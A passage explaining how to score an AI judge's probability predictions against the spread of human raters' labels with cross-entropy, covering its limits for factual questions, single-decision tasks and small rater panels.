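All these corrections assume that each item has one right answer. To test whether a judge can predict how opinion divides, an experimenter can keep every rater's label and ask the judge for probabilities. A common score is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(the probability that the judge gave to each rater's answer), where lower is better. Suppose 60% of raters call a remark offensive. A judge who gives "offensive" a probability of 60% scores 0.67, the best possible, while one who gives it 99% scores 1.85.

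On a factual question, the same score penalises a judge for knowing more than the raters. If 60% of raters think that a program has a bug and the judge has found it, a justified 99% still scores 1.85. The judge would score better by predicting how the raters split than by reporting its own confidence.

Gordon and colleagues object to this kind of scoring for systems that must make one decision. A website has to either keep a comment or remove it, so even if a model predicts a 60–40 split perfectly, at least 40% of people will disagree with the outcome. They also point out that the raw spread of ratings includes accidental errors by raters. Small panels add further noise. With five raters per item, the share who choose an answer typically differs from the population's share by about 20 percentage points when opinion is closely divided.

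Scoring against the spread of raters' labels therefore suits tasks such as predicting whether the public would find an answer offensive, provided each item has many raters. It also suits tests of whether a judge recognises contested cases. In debate and consultancy experiments, the judge usually has to decide which of two answers is true, so the spread is more useful for identifying items that need a trusted label.
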